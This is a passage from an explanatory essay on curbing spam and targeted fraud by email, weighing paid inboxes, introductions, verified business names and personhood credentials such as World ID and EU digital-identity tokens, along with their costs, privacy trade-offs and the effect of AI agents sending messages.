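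Earn's rule is almost the reverse of an attention bond, because the sender pays only if the message is welcome. Cryptocurrency promoters kept writing, and the author kept rejecting them. But the rule gives a busy recipient a reason to answer, which a returned bond does not.

Newer services charge much less. Ultra Dune, in *I built a pay-to-email service*, offers an address that costs one cent to write to. Rythm's *The best way to stop spam emails in 2026* advertises a charge of four cents, which goes to the recipient. Rythm says a campaign of 100,000 emails would cost $4,000. That would stop ordinary spam, but a spear phisher's cost per email would rise only from three cents to seven. If 10% of people click, as in the test by Czybik and colleagues, each click would cost 70 cents instead of 30. Neither company gives any results. Another paid inbox, VipInbox, launched in January 2026 and had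 35 followers and one review on Product Hunt.

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a simulation with up to 16,000 AI agents and no people. The agents could read only some of their messages, and one agent had to find others that shared its interest. Under heavy spam, agents that read messages in order of arrival never saw its request. When they read messages with a refundable deposit first, the searching agent found about 60% of the agents it was looking for.

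This result is weak evidence of whether deposits would work in practice. The researchers deliberately used enough spam that reading in order would fail, and at first only genuine requests carried deposits. When a spammer paid the same deposit, the advantage disappeared. When the spammer paid double, agents stopped reading genuine requests altogether. Real spammers often couldn't afford this, but a fraudster with a specific target could.

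Paid inboxes probably haven't become common because the first people to use them get most of the trouble and few of the benefits. A stranger asked for four cents has to open an account just to write to one person, and most will write to somebody else. If everyone used the same system, senders would spend a few minutes opening an account only once. Van Alstyne said that the idea needed a critical mass and expected it to spread quickly if large internet providers adopted it. They have had little reason to, since filters already remove most bulk spam for free, and charging strangers would bring complaints from them and from users who missed their messages.

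### Introductions and verified businesses

People can also vouch for one another. If a friend copies a stranger into an email, the recipient's software can add the stranger to the allowlist. Loder and colleagues call this a letter of introduction. It costs nothing, and the friend has a reason to be careful, since a bad introduction would embarrass them. To get onto the allowlist this way, a fraudster has to fool or impersonate the friend.

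Introductions work badly for people with few connections. A graduate new to a city may know nobody who knows a local employer. Longer chains of introductions tend to break because each person has to read the request and pass it on. In a simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, half of 1,005 agents read messages with deposits first and the rest read messages in order of arrival. Direct requests found 42% as many suitable agents as when everyone used deposits, but requests forwarded between agents found only 5% as many.

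A company or public authority can also vouch for a business's name, as in call branding. This gives an honest firm a reputation to lose, but it does little for a new company and nothing for a private person.

### Proving that one is a person

A personhood credential lets someone prove digitally that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to link what a person does on different services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

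The issuer first checks the person in a way that software can't fake, such as in person or against a government record, then issues a credential that stays on the person's phone. When they join a service, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a pseudonym for that service only. If the service bans them, they can't come back under a new name, because the same credential would produce the same pseudonym.

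A mail provider could use this to limit each person to, say, 20 first contacts a day. A spammer would then need 600,000 people's credentials to send, in one day, the 12 million emails that Storm needed to make one sale. Targeted fraud would still be possible, because a fraudster who succeeds with one person in 100 could find a victim every five days and take $1,500 from each. The limit would also apply separately at each provider, since providers couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same person.

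The best-known system is from World, Sam Altman's company, which scans people's irises with a device called an orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. Tinder was bringing the check to its American users, and DL News reports that World was working with Zoom on a way to show that someone in a meeting isn't a deepfake. These services can offer the check as an optional extra, but a North American who accepted first contact only from people with a World ID would shut out more than 99% of the people around them.

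The European Union may reach more people. Its member states must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes to use it for anonymous proofs on websites, in three steps:

1. The wallet shows the person's official identity to a single registered issuer.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later.
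3. The person's browser gives a token to each website that asks for one, and the site learns only that some person vouches for the visitor.

A mail provider could presumably ask for a token with a first contact in the same way. But the limit on tokens doesn't yet work, because the current wallet design lets people delete the pseudonym they use with the issuer and get a new one, so one person could collect several batches. Porcelli's tokens also carry no lasting pseudonym. This protects privacy better than the version by Adler and colleagues, but a recipient can't permanently block someone who abuses the system.

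### Exclusion, privacy and rented identities

Any credential leaves out some people, such as those who have no official documents or suitable phone, live where nobody issues the credential, or refuse to have their eyes scanned. Adler and colleagues list unequal access as a risk, along with harm to free expression and the power that issuers would gain. Having several issuers would give people more choice but would also let one person hold several credentials. If a site accepts three issuers that each give out *k* tokens per person, someone who signs up with all three can get 3*k*.

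Privacy depends on who issues the credential and how. In Porcelli's design, a government that ran the issuer couldn't see which sites a person visited, but it would know who had collected tokens. It could also stop someone from getting more by cancelling their official identity. If people needed tokens to contact strangers, a government could silence a critic this way.

People can also sell or rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that people rented out their accounts on Idena, an online system that checked that its members were human with tests they took at the same time. World pays people in its own cryptocurrency for a scan, and DL News has reported on hustlers who exploited homeless people at its scanning stations. Suppose a credential good for 20 first contacts rents for $1 a day. That is five cents a message, far too much for bulk spam but very little for targeted fraud, so the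 rental price has much the same effect as a small bond.

Some fraudsters employ people, so they don't need to rent anything. Gressel and colleagues describe a scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, who could make 6,000 first contacts a day if each made 20. The bosses could also force trafficked workers to hand over their credentials.

Credentials do not keep out AI, and they probably shouldn't, because a friend's AI assistant that calls to arrange dinner is acting for a real person. World's AgentKit lets verified people authorise AI agents, and Porcelli's design treats a program as the person who vouches for it, so the program uses up that person's tokens. This allows useful assistants while limiting how much any one person's software can send. But a recipient still can't tell whether the person wrote the message or has even read it.

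AI agents also make a daily limit less effective. Few people now write to 20 strangers a day, because it takes too long. If 100 million people let their agents use the full allowance of 20, the agents would send two billion first contacts a day. A lower limit would reduce this, but it would also stop journalists and job seekers who have good reason to write to many people. A compromise would give each verified person a few free first contacts a week and require a bond for any more, so that people without money could still write to a few strangers.
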